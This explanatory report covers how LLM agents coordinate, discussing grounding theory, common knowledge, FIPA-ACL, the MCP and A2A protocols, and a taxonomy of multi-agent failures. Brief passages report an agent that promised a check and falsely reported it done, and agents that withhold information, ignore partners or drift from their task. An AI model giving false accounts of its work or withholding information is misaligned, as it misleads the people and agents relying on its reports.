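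Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed team orders, changing one thing at a time. The guard in the table is a check in the ordering software that blocked payment until the agent had read all its waiting messages.

| Share of failed orders that met the request when rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may pay | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Guard: read all messages before paying | 73.1% | 62.3% |

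The first row is the baseline, since many failed orders succeed on a second try by luck. The guard added about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Much like a version check in a database, it prevents an agent from committing its choice until it has taken in what changed since it last looked. Telling agents in their instructions not to pay early helped less than enforcing the rule in software. Even with the guard, about a quarter of Opus 5's reruns and more than a third of Sonnet 5's ended in an order that ignored the request.

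## How agents can confirm that a message was understood

A guard like the one in the group-order tests can ensure that an agent reads its messages before it acts, but not that it understands them as the sender meant them. If agent A writes that delivery dates are now year-month-day and agent B replies "understood", A learns little, because B could reply that way however it interpreted the message. People face the same problem in conversation and have habits for dealing with it.

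### How people check

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which speakers and listeners build common ground. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know, and know that the others know. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. In Clark and Brennan's view, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she had understood it.

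Each contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener shows evidence of understanding it. During acceptance, the listener may be in any of four states, each with a counterpart for agents.

| State | A listener | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Did not notice that anyone spoke | The message is still waiting outside B's context window |
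| 1 | Noticed, but did not hear the words correctly | The message arrived damaged |
| 2 | Heard the words, but did not understand them | The message is valid, but B takes the date to be the customer's local date |
| 3 | Understood what the speaker meant | B knows that the date is in UTC |

Ordinary software can often detect states 0 and 1, but it can't distinguish state 2 from state 3. Similarly, no validator could identify the restaurant orders that were valid JSON but wrong.

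Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so whenever they see no sign of trouble. A listener can give this evidence by saying "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by making a reply that fits what the speaker meant. In one of their examples, Groucho Marx tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico thinks he has understood, so he would not ask for clarification, but Groucho can tell from the reply that he has not.

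Relevant replies also keep people from acknowledging each other forever. If every "uh huh" needed its own "uh huh", no conversation could move on. An answer to a question is evidence that the listener understood it, and is also the next contribution to the conversation.

People stop checking when they believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion is strict for telephone numbers. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, and operators read out long numbers in short groups.

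### Asking which time zone

If B notices that A's message gives no time zone, it can ask, learn that the time zone is UTC, and write the client accordingly. The harder case is when B doesn't notice the omission and assumes that the server sends the customer's local date. B then has no reason to ask, so A has to seek positive evidence that B understood.

Repeating A's words is weak evidence that B understood them. Repetition is enough for a telephone number, where only the digits matter, but B could repeat "year-month-day" perfectly and still assume the wrong time zone. B can give better evidence by predicting the result in a particular case, such as "A parcel due in Tokyo at 08:00 on 4 April will appear in the app as 4 April." A knows that the server uses UTC and will return 2026-04-03 for that parcel, so it can find the conflict before B writes any code. The likely interpretations must give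 different results in the chosen case. A parcel due in London at noon would not expose the error, because its date is the same in UTC.

Questions and read-backs take effort. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise their combined work, and the easiest way to do so depends on the medium. With email, replies come late and unrelated messages arrive in between, so changing speakers takes more effort and people try to do more in each turn. Messages between agents have the same drawbacks. When B asks a question, A's model has to process its whole context window again to answer, and B must wait or guess. A can usually save work for both by giving the time zone in its first message, and B should ask when the answer would change what it does.

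LLM agents are inconsistent about checking their understanding. The best models in HiddenBench asked for more information when they encountered a new fact, while weaker ones tended to agree too early. Some agents in CooperBench never answered a partner's question. Both benchmarks mainly tested models from 2025, and neither measures the separate effect of clarifying questions.

### Common knowledge

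Even after a careful read-back, some doubt remains. B may not know whether A received the read-back, and A may not know whether B received its reply. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out what it would take to remove every doubt of this kind. Write Kᵢφ for "agent i knows that φ is true". For a group of agents, they define:

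- Eφ: everyone in the group knows φ, so Kᵢφ holds for every agent i.
- E²φ = E(Eφ): everyone knows that everyone knows φ.
- Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ), and so on for every k.
- Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …: φ is common knowledge.

The weakest form of group knowledge is distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. The agents in a hidden profile task start with only distributed knowledge of the right answer.

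Whether one agent knows what another knows can matter in practice. Suppose two children, Alice and Bob, both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father says this aloud, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known at once that he was muddy. She must therefore be muddy, and Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself. Before the announcement, Alice knew that at least one child was muddy, but not that Bob knew it. If the father had told each child privately, without the other's knowledge, neither could have worked it out.

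When agent A sends agents B and C separate messages about a new date format, both know the format, but B doesn't know that C knows it unless the message lists its recipients. Even then, B can't be sure that C's copy arrived.

### The two generals

The database researcher Jim Gray posed the coordinated-attack problem in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger.

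General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn." A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B acknowledges it. B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived, and A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each delivery adds only one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan. After the second, A knows that B knows it, and after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it.

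Halpern and Moses consider generals who follow fixed rules that make them attack either together or not at all, with neither attacking if no message arrives. They prove that no number of messages is enough for these generals to attack.

1. With no messages delivered, there is no attack.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are never enough for an attack, but that k + 1 can be.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the sender would also attack if it were lost.
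4. The generals always attack together, so the receiver would also attack without the last message.
5. Then k messages were enough, which contradicts step 2.

The only rules that never leave a general attacking alone are ones under which nobody ever attacks, even when every messenger gets through. Halpern and Moses also show that this is because generals following correct rules attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them. Messages that may get lost can't create common knowledge, so a fact can become common knowledge in such a system only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. For example, if two agents share a clock, the time is common knowledge between them at five o'clock.

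Even if every message arrives, uncertainty about when it arrives can prevent common knowledge. Suppose each message arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both agents know this. If A sends a message at time t, A can't be sure that B has it until t + ε. B can't tell whether the message was instant or late, so B can't be sure that A is sure until ε seconds after receiving it, which may be as late as t + 2ε. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. If they share a clock and A writes the sending time in the message, it becomes common knowledge at t + ε that A sent the message. But real clocks never agree exactly, so strictly speaking neither practical systems nor people can create new common knowledge.

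### What the theorem leaves possible

People and computers still reach agreements every day, because few tasks need the certainty that the generals demand. Halpern and Moses note that a plan can succeed with high probability. If the enemy catches each messenger independently with probability 0.1, A can send three with the same message and attack without waiting for a reply. The chance that B hears nothing is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. More messengers would reduce the risk further but never to zero. When messages may never arrive, no rules can guarantee even the weaker result that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

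Developers can also remove the need to act together. B can first release an app that reads both 03/04/2026 and 2026-04-03, and A can change the shop's server after hearing that most customers have installed it. This avoids the generals' problem, which would arise if the server and app had to change formats at the same instant. One acknowledgement is enough, and if it gets lost, the server just changes later.

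A shared store doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Halpern and Moses observe that if processors' knowledge is simply the content of a common memory, then whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. LLM agents don't meet that condition, because agent B may not have read agent A's entry in the store.

The theorem also assumes that a general who receives a message understands it. For agents on one company's machines, delivering a message is often easier than making sure it is understood. If A tells B to use "the standard format", A can't tell which format B has in mind from acknowledgements alone, however many B sends.

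### Retries and commit records

Real systems rely on weaker delivery guarantees. Suppose the shop's lead agent asks a payments agent to refund an order and hears nothing for 30 seconds. The lead can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. After such a timeout, the software usually resends the request, which can produce two refunds. According to Yuan and colleagues, protocols commonly guarantee that a message will arrive at least once, and they prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every copy. When the payments software receives a key it has already handled, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Ordinary software should create the key and resend the original text, since a model that rewrites the request may change the wording or even the amount.

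A commit record settles whether a group has made a decision. For example, a lead agent asks A and B whether they are ready to change formats, and each records "ready" in a database. The lead then writes "change" there, and that entry is the decision. If B misses the announcement, it can look up the entry, and if the lead crashes before writing it, nobody changes. However, A may switch before B has read the entry. Halpern and Moses describe the same gap in databases spread over several sites, where a "window of vulnerability" lasts until every site has committed. Developers can shorten the window, but the theorem implies that they can't remove it.

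### KQML and FIPA-ACL

B can't tell from retries and commit records whether a message is an order, a suggestion or news. Agent languages of the 1990s addressed this by giving every message a type, following philosophers' idea that people perform actions, such as promising, by speaking. Researchers funded by the US defence department created the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), in which an agent could mark a message as, for example, a statement of fact or a question. Different projects then gave the types different meanings.

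The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with formal definitions in its own language, FIPA-ACL. FIPA (2002) defines 22 message types. These five would be useful in the shop:

| Type | Example | What the sender's state must be |
|---|---|---|
| `inform` | "The dates are in UTC." | Believes it, and does not think that the receiver already has a view on it |
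| `confirm` | "Yes, the dates are in UTC." | Believes it, and thinks that the receiver is unsure |
| `query-ref` | "Which time zone are the dates in?" | Does not know the answer |
| `request` | "Add a time-zone field." | Does not think that the receiver already intends to do it |
| `propose` | "I will add the field if you read it." | Will intend to do it once the receiver wants it and the conditions hold |

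B's question about the time zone would look like this, where `iota ?x` stands for "the one x such that":

```
(query-ref
  :sender (agent-identifier :name agent-b)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name agent-a))
  :content "((iota ?x (time-zone delivery-date ?x)))"
  :reply-with question-7
  :language fipa-sl)
```

For agent i to inform agent j of φ, the standard sets a precondition and an intended effect:

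- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way or the other. So the sender, i, must believe φ and must not think that the receiver, j, already has an opinion about it. The message is intended to make j believe φ, but the standard doesn't guarantee this. The receiver is entitled to conclude only that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver comes to believe φ depends on how much it trusts the sender.

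These types give little help with grounding. None of the 22 means "I have understood you", not even `confirm`. B could come close by sending an `inform` about its own beliefs, for example that it takes the dates to be in UTC. The only type the standard requires every agent to support is `not-understood`, which reports that a message made no sense to the receiver and gives a reason. This is negative evidence in Clark and Brennan's terms, and Chico would not have sent it.

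### Whether anyone can check an agent's beliefs

If A sends `inform` without believing the content, it has broken the standard, but B has no way to find out. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) calls the task of deciding whether a program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it uses the language the conformance-testing problem. Checking the form of messages is trivial, but checking their meaning would require attributing beliefs and intentions to a program, and Wooldridge pointed out that nobody understood how to do that for the kind of beliefs in FIPA's definitions. FIPA acknowledges in the standard that it has not solved conformance testing, and it does not address agents that have reasons to be insincere.

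Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with knowledge defined by the program's states. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation where the agent would be in the same state. An `inform` complies with its definition if the sender knows the content in this sense, which a person can try to prove from the code. His small language also has `commit`, which guarantees that an action will happen before some condition becomes true, and `refrain`, which rules out an action while a condition holds. He showed that a simple example program met the definitions.

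An LLM agent is far harder to analyse, because a proof would have to cover every text the model might read and write. Decoding the model's hidden states might give some evidence of what it treats as true, but this requires access to those states.

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* objects to definitions in terms of belief for a related reason. In most applications, independent developers build the agents in different ways, so nobody can determine the agents' beliefs and intentions uniformly. Singh instead defines a message by the public commitment it creates. If A tells B that the dates are in UTC, A becomes answerable to B for the truth of that claim, whatever A's model believed. If B accepts A's request to release the new app by Friday, B is committed to A to release it by then. Anyone with the message log and the results can check whether an agent has met its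 commitments.

A shared list of commitments suits LLM agents, which don't always keep their promises. One CooperBench agent promised a check and wrongly reported it as done. With such a list, software could have looked for the check and marked the promise as broken.

Commitments should be testable. If the list says only that the server will use "the standard format", A and B can each keep the commitment as they understand it and still produce an app that shows the wrong day. A better entry would be the parcel due in Tokyo at 08:00 on 4 April. A would be responsible for what the server returns for that parcel and B for the date that appears on the customer's phone, and one test could check both.

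## What the published protocols, MCP and A2A, standardise

So far, all three agents in the online shop have had one owner, who could give them a common database, message format and list of commitments. Now suppose the shop runs the server and agent A, while another company makes the phone app and runs agent B. Neither company can see inside the other's systems, so they need published rules for how A finds B, gives it a task and learns that the task is done.

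The two best-known standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets an agent delegate a task to an agent that somebody else built.

### MCP: connecting an agent to tools and data

An agent that answers questions about orders needs access to the order database. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pair of agent program and service, so ten programs and twenty services could need 200 connectors. If they all follow the same protocol, each program and service needs only one, or 30 in total.

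In MCP, the service runs a server, and the agent's software contains a client that connects to it. Model Context Protocol's overview lists what a server can offer: tools (functions that the model can call), resources (data to read) and prompts (ready-made instructions). A tool call works like this:

1. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema.
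2. The client puts this list into the model's context window.
3. The model writes a request to use one of the tools.
4. The client sends the request to the server as `tools/call`.
5. The server runs the function, and the client adds the result to the context window.

The request in step 4 looks like this in the current version, which the project released on 28 July 2026:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
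  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_order",
    "arguments": { "order_number": 5012 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": { "name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0" }
    }
  }
}
```

The messages use JSON-RPC, an older general format in which one program asks another to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request.

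### Why MCP dropped its sessions

In earlier versions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake, after which the server could give the client a session ID and keep a record of the session. This caused trouble for large services that run on many machines, because each request had to reach a machine that had this record. The July release removed the handshake and the sessions. Every request now carries all the protocol information the server needs, so any machine can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

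Some tools need to keep state between calls, such as one that gathers a batch of orders for export. The server can return a handle, such as `batch-17`, in an ordinary result, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this works better than a hidden session, because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. It should also suit multi-agent systems, since one agent can send the handle to another, provided that the server lets both use it.

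The release also changed how a tool asks for missing information. The server returns a result of type `input_required` that contains its questions. The client gets the answers, usually from the user, and resends the original call with the answers attached. The database company Supabase plans to use this to confirm a new project's cost before creating it, or to check before running a query that would delete data.

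MCP now also covers part of the stale-copy problem. When a client reads a resource, the reply includes `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat its copy as fresh. Clients can also subscribe to change notices. Parakhin compared these two methods, expiry and notification, for shared documents. Both keep the client's copy fresh, but neither changes text already in a model's context window.

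### A2A: finding the other company's agent

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces A2A to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message contains one or more parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data. An artifact is something that a task produced, which is a narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere.

Agent A's software first fetches the app maker's Agent Card, which sits at a fixed place on the company's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. In short form, it might be:

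```json
{
  "name": "App Maker Agent",
  "description": "Changes and tests the shop's phone app",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "update-client", "name": "Update the app",
      "description": "Change how the app reads and shows server data" }
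  ]
}
```

A full card also states how callers must prove who they are and lists the agent's interfaces, which are the ways of reaching it, with a web address for each. A2A has three standard interfaces, which must all offer the same functions, and the client uses the first one listed that it supports.

The fixed location helps only if A already knows which company to ask. To find a suitable company, A needs a registry or a person's advice.

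### Sending the task and answering a question

A then sends a message. The role `ROLE_USER` marks the side that made the request, even when that side is an agent.

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Make the app read delivery dates as year-month-day." }
    ]
  }
}
```

For a simple question, B may reply with a message and be done. For real work, its server creates a task. In this case B notices that the request gives no time zone, so it pauses the task and asks:

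```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-88",
    "contextId": "context-12",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "Are the dates in UTC or in the customer's time zone?" }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A replies with a new message containing the identifier `task-88`, and B continues the task. The `contextId` groups this task with any later ones in the same conversation.

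A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine states. One is a placeholder for an unknown state, and the table lists the other eight.

| State | Meaning | What A can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | B's server has acknowledged the task | Wait or cancel |
| Working | B is working on it | Wait or cancel |
| Input required | B needs an answer | Send a message with the task's identifier |
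| Authorisation required | B needs permission for a step | Arrange the permission |
| Completed | B reports success | Use the artifacts |
| Failed | B stopped with an error | Start a new task |
| Cancelled | The task ended early | Start a new task |
| Rejected | B declined the work | Ask somebody else |

"Submitted" only acknowledges receipt, so it gives A no evidence that B understood the request. The input-required state is more useful for that. Even when B has no question, it could use this state to send back a test case, such as the date the app will show for the parcel due in Tokyo, and wait for A to confirm. The standard doesn't require this. If B's model assumes local time, the task goes from submitted to completed without B asking.

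The last four states are final. If A wants a change to finished work, it has to start a new task in the same context, according to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*. This lets A trace every artifact to the request that produced it, but A may then hold two versions of the same artifact. An earlier edition of that document left it to the client to track the latest version, on the grounds that only the client can judge which result it accepts. A2A therefore has no equivalent of the notices in Token Coherence, and the shop has to tell its own agents which version to use.

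### Following the work

A can learn about B's progress in three ways:

- **Polling:** A's software asks for the task's state at intervals. This works everywhere, but the news arrives late and many of the requests are wasted.
- **Streaming:** A's software keeps a connection open, and B's server sends each change of state and each piece of an artifact as it happens.
- **Push notifications:** A's software registers a web address, and B's server calls it when the state changes. This suits tasks that take hours.

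B's server must send events in the order they occurred. If A's connection breaks, A can subscribe again. The new stream begins with the task's current state, so A can't miss a change between checking the state and subscribing.

A2A requires each push notification to be sent at least once, so the same one may arrive more than once, and A's software should be able to handle duplicates. If A sends a task, gets no reply and sends it again, B's server may use the `messageId` to recognise the repeat, but it doesn't have to. A developer who wants to avoid paying for the same work twice has to check how the other company's server behaves.

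By default, A's first request gets no reply until B has finished or needs something. Ghumare considers this sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, during which other software on the route may time out. A developer can ask for an immediate reply instead. The specification is inconsistent, though, because its description of the operation requires an immediate reply in every case.

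### What version 1.0 changed

A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. The second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, lists the differences. These are the main ones:

| | Before | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Where to reach an agent | One web address | An ordered list of interfaces, each with its protocol version |
| Operation names | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
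| State names | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Telling text from data | A label called `kind` | The name of the field itself, such as `text` or `data` |
| Finding earlier tasks | By identifier only | `ListTasks`, with filters |

Most of these changes affect only spelling, but an old program that waits for the word `working` will not recognise `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. Clients therefore give the protocol version in a header with each request, and a server has to treat a request without that header as version 0.3. An agent that supports only 1.0 rejects such a request with an error. An agent can serve both old and new clients by listing both versions on its card.

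Version 1.0 also requires a server's stream to contain either a single message or a task followed by updates, not a mixture. Software libraries that used to accept mixtures now report an error while the agent is running, and Ghumare calls this the most common problem when developers upgrade.

`ListTasks` does the most to keep agents in step. If A crashes and restarts with an empty context window, its software can request all the tasks in `context-12` and see which are finished and which are waiting for an answer. Previously, a client that lost its task identifiers could not recover the work.

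### Agents that do not show their work

One of A2A's guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents cooperate based on what they declare and send, without sharing their reasoning, plans, memory or tools. A company may not want to show another its source code, its prompts or which model it uses. It can also replace the model without telling anyone.

A2A synchronises the status of a task but not what the agents know. Suppose agent B is working on an app for agent A and finds that some phones will not update until Monday. A sees only that the task is in progress, and later that it is complete. It learns about the delay only if B decides to report it.

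The place where B puts such a fact also matters. The specification warns that clients must not rely on messages for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some of them, and B's server need not keep them all in the task's history. Results belong in artifacts. A careful app maker would have B return something like this:

```json
{
  "artifactId": "release-note",
  "name": "Client update",
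  "parts": [
    { "data": {
        "app_version": "5.2",
        "reads_format": "YYYY-MM-DD",
        "time_zone": "UTC",
        "on_all_phones_from": "2026-12-07" } }
  ]
}
```

B defined every field inside `data`. A2A requires the artifact to have an identifier and at least one part, but doesn't prescribe its contents. A2A's own timestamps, such as the time a task changed state, must be in UTC. Dates inside an artifact don't have to be, so two companies could both follow the standard and still show the customer the wrong delivery day.

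Companies can close part of this gap with extensions. An extension is a published definition of extra fields, such as latitude and longitude for a location. Each extension has its own address, which includes a version. If the shop and the app maker both support a delivery-date extension, they at least agree on the fields. An incompatible change requires a new address, and software must not silently fall back to an older version.

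Opacity also rules out some remedies for poor handoffs. Companies that hide their agents' traces from each other can't follow Cognition's advice to share them in full, and they can't copy one model's cache into another. But B doesn't have to read through A's dead ends, and skipping them sometimes helped in the handoff experiments. Whatever A sends has to be complete enough for an agent with no other information, and in most cases the sending model determines whether it is.

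### What authentication proves

A2A uses standard web security methods. The shop's software should check the certificate of the app maker's server to confirm that it has reached the right company. The app maker's server must check the shop's credentials on every request and then applies its own rules about what the shop may do. An Agent Card can also have a digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it since.

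These checks let each side verify who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. If B reports that all tests pass, and the report comes from the app maker's server with valid credentials, the shop knows only that the app maker's agent wrote it. Perfect authentication would have reliably identified the sender of the false report in CooperBench, but it would not have corrected the report. Likewise, "completed" means only that B's server has marked the task as complete, so the shop still has to run the app and check the date.

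Likewise, the signature on a card proves that the app maker claims its agent has a skill, such as updating the app, but doesn't prove that the agent has it. Ghumare compares the examples that accompany a skill to advertising copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work.

Authentication still stops a stranger from sending tasks in the shop's name, and it lets the shop hold the right company responsible when a report turns out to be false. In Singh's terms, it establishes who made the commitment. A2A also guards against misuse of its notifications. A client can ask a server to send them to any web address. An attacker might give an address inside a private network, so servers should refuse to call such addresses.

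### Other protocols and what they are for

Three protocols share the initials ACP. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol treated every agent as a simple web service. It did much the same job as A2A and merged into it in August 2025. The Agent Connect Protocol comes from AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started. It streams events and groups them into threads, which an agent can copy when it passes part of a task to another agent. AgentUnion's ACP gives each agent a domain name and includes rules for charging for work.

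The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for open networks of agents with no central operator. Each agent publishes a description of the actions it offers, with their inputs and outputs and any step that needs a person's approval. Other proposals are narrower. Agents.json describes how to combine several calls to a company's existing web services, for example to create a spreadsheet, add a row and share the link. Agent Protocol, from AGI, Inc., gives developers a uniform way to start an agent, watch its steps and collect its output, whatever software the agent runs on.

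*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* sorts nine protocols by who or what the agent communicates with, what they carry, whether they keep a record of earlier exchanges, how agents find each other and how flexible their schemas are. All the agent-to-agent protocols in the sample keep some record of the session, and few let agents find each other without a central directory. The paper predicts short-term pressure towards protocols that connect agents to both tools and other agents. MCP has already moved in this direction with a tasks extension, which lets a client start a long job and check on it later, much as in A2A.

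The paper predicts that several protocols will be used in layers in the long term, because no single protocol can be versatile, efficient and easy to adopt at once. Agora's designers gave the same reason for letting agents switch between prose and routines. Protocols are already used in layers. According to Ghumare, an agent that receives a task over A2A typically calls its own tools over MCP to do the work.

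### Who runs the standards

Anthropic proposed MCP in 2024. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The A2A project's founding members were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs and which already housed MCP.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by any one vendor. Housing both standards together may also make it easier to keep them from overlapping. Companies that sell agents still do most of the work on both, so neutral governance protects them from one another more than it protects their customers. The rules on change may matter more to customers. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

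### How many people use them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Both figures greatly exceed the number of developers, because automated systems download the same library every time they rebuild a program, but they do show rapid growth. Honeycomb, whose customers search records of how their software behaves, provides a better measure of use. It reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month, and credits MCP for this.

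Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 100 technology companies supported A2A in April 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, which also looks back on the first year, gives more than 150 supporting organisations. An organisation can support a standard by putting its name on a list, so neither number measures how many agents at different companies send each other tasks. The Linux Foundation also reports production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but does not say how much.

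There is firmer evidence that developers can use A2A. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, and Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 in the company's agent framework within seven weeks of the release. The JavaScript library did not support version 1.0 until 22 July, four months after the specification came out. Many agents using A2A today probably still run the older version.

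MCP looks well established on these figures, while demand for A2A is harder to judge. That would not be surprising, since nearly every agent needs tools, but a company needs A2A only when its agents work with agents it does not control. Anthropic's thousand agents, which all had one owner, could coordinate through a database and Git.

### What 18 protocols cover

Yuan and colleagues, who separate delivery, form and meaning, marked 18 protocols on nine points. Thirteen protocols got full marks for defining a means of transport, and 12 for message schemas. Three of the points concern meaning: clarification (whether the protocol provides for asking what a message means), context alignment (whether it helps agents keep a common context) and verification (whether it provides for checking that a result is what the sender intended). The table shows these marks for the protocols described above and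 for Agora.

| Protocol | Clarification | Context alignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| A2A | Full | Full | Partial |
| Agora | Full | Full | Full |
| ANP | Little or none | Full | Full |
| ACP (AGNTCY) | Little or none | Full | Partial |
| ACP (IBM) | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| ACP (AgentUnion) | Little or none | Partial | Partial |
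| Agents.json | Little or none | Partial | Little or none |
| Agent Protocol | Little or none | Full | Little or none |

Clarification is the least supported of the three. Besides A2A and Agora, the survey names only PXP, a lesser-known protocol, as explicitly supporting it. Context alignment is better supported, with eight protocols receiving the survey's top rating.

The marks are judgements from reading specifications, not test results, and some are open to dispute. MCP gets nothing for clarification, although a tool's server can stop and ask for a missing detail. That might deserve partial credit, even though the question normally goes to the user and not to another agent. A2A gets full marks, yet elsewhere in the survey Yuan and colleagues group it with MCP among protocols that don't specify how agents should settle an ambiguity. Both descriptions are fair, because A2A gives B a standard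 way to ask a question but relies on B's model to recognise when it needs to ask. The survey also describes MCP's opening handshake, so it predates the July release.

Yuan and colleagues warn that when a protocol doesn't deal with meaning, developers write their own rules into prompts and connecting software. Each company does so differently, which adds hidden work whenever somebody wants to connect a new agent.

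It is less clear that a protocol should standardise more. FIPA's agent language from the 1990s defined the meaning of every message type, but no one could check whether agents complied. A smaller addition might work better, such as a standard field for a test case that both sides must pass.

### Experiments that compare protocols

Few researchers have run the same task over several protocols. Du and colleagues did so in ProtocolBench and found that no protocol was best at everything. Their 2025 tests predate A2A 1.0 and did not include MCP. They also compared particular implementations, so a slow result may be due to the software rather than the protocol.

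In the LDP experiment, typed fields saved far more tokens than A2A's JSON wrapping did, which suggests that the choice of envelope matters less than its contents. A part of an A2A message can hold either text or typed data. In one of the specification's examples, a client asks for a list of support tickets with a given schema, and the reply is a text string containing JSON.

Neither experiment tested clarification, where the survey found the largest differences between protocols. A direct test would send the same ambiguous request, such as the one for a flight to Springfield, over several protocols and count how often the receiving agent asks which Springfield the customer means. If the survey's marks matter in practice, agents using A2A or Agora should ask more often than agents using the others. If asking depends mostly on whether the model notices the ambiguity, changing the model would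 affect the count much more than changing the protocol.

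## How often communication fails and when a team beats one agent

A standard such as A2A gives agent B a way to ask which time zone agent A means, but B still has to notice that it should ask. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) counts how often agents fail to ask when they should, along with other failures that occur when agents work together.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

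Cemri and colleagues started with 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five open-source multi-agent systems. Six experts read them without a prepared list of failures, noted what went wrong, grouped similar cases, and stopped when new traces showed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately, five at a time, and reworded the failure definitions wherever they disagreed. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

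The resulting list, MAST, has 14 failure types. OpenAI's o1 model then used it to label 1,642 traces from seven systems. In a check against the experts' labels, o1 caught 77% of the failures they marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct, so the totals are approximate.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, 44.2% of all failures come from the system's design, such as agents repeating finished steps or not knowing when to stop. Another 23.5% come from poor checking of the result. The remaining 32.3% are what Cemri and colleagues call inter-agent misalignment. Earlier versions give different shares. These are the six types of misalignment, with examples from the shop:

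| Failure | Share of all failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and action don't match | 13.2% | B works out that it needs a time zone, then writes code without one |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | C, whose job is the tests, starts redesigning the order page |
| No request for clarification | 6.8% | B guesses what "the standard format" means |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A and B start their discussion of formats again from the beginning |
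| Ignored input | 1.9% | A warns B about empty dates, and B's code assumes there are none |
| Withheld information | 0.85% | A knows about the empty dates and doesn't mention them |

Of these, only not asking, ignoring a message and withholding information are failures to communicate in the ordinary sense. Together they make up a little under 10% of all failures. The largest type, in which an agent decides on one action and takes another, can just as easily happen to an agent working alone.

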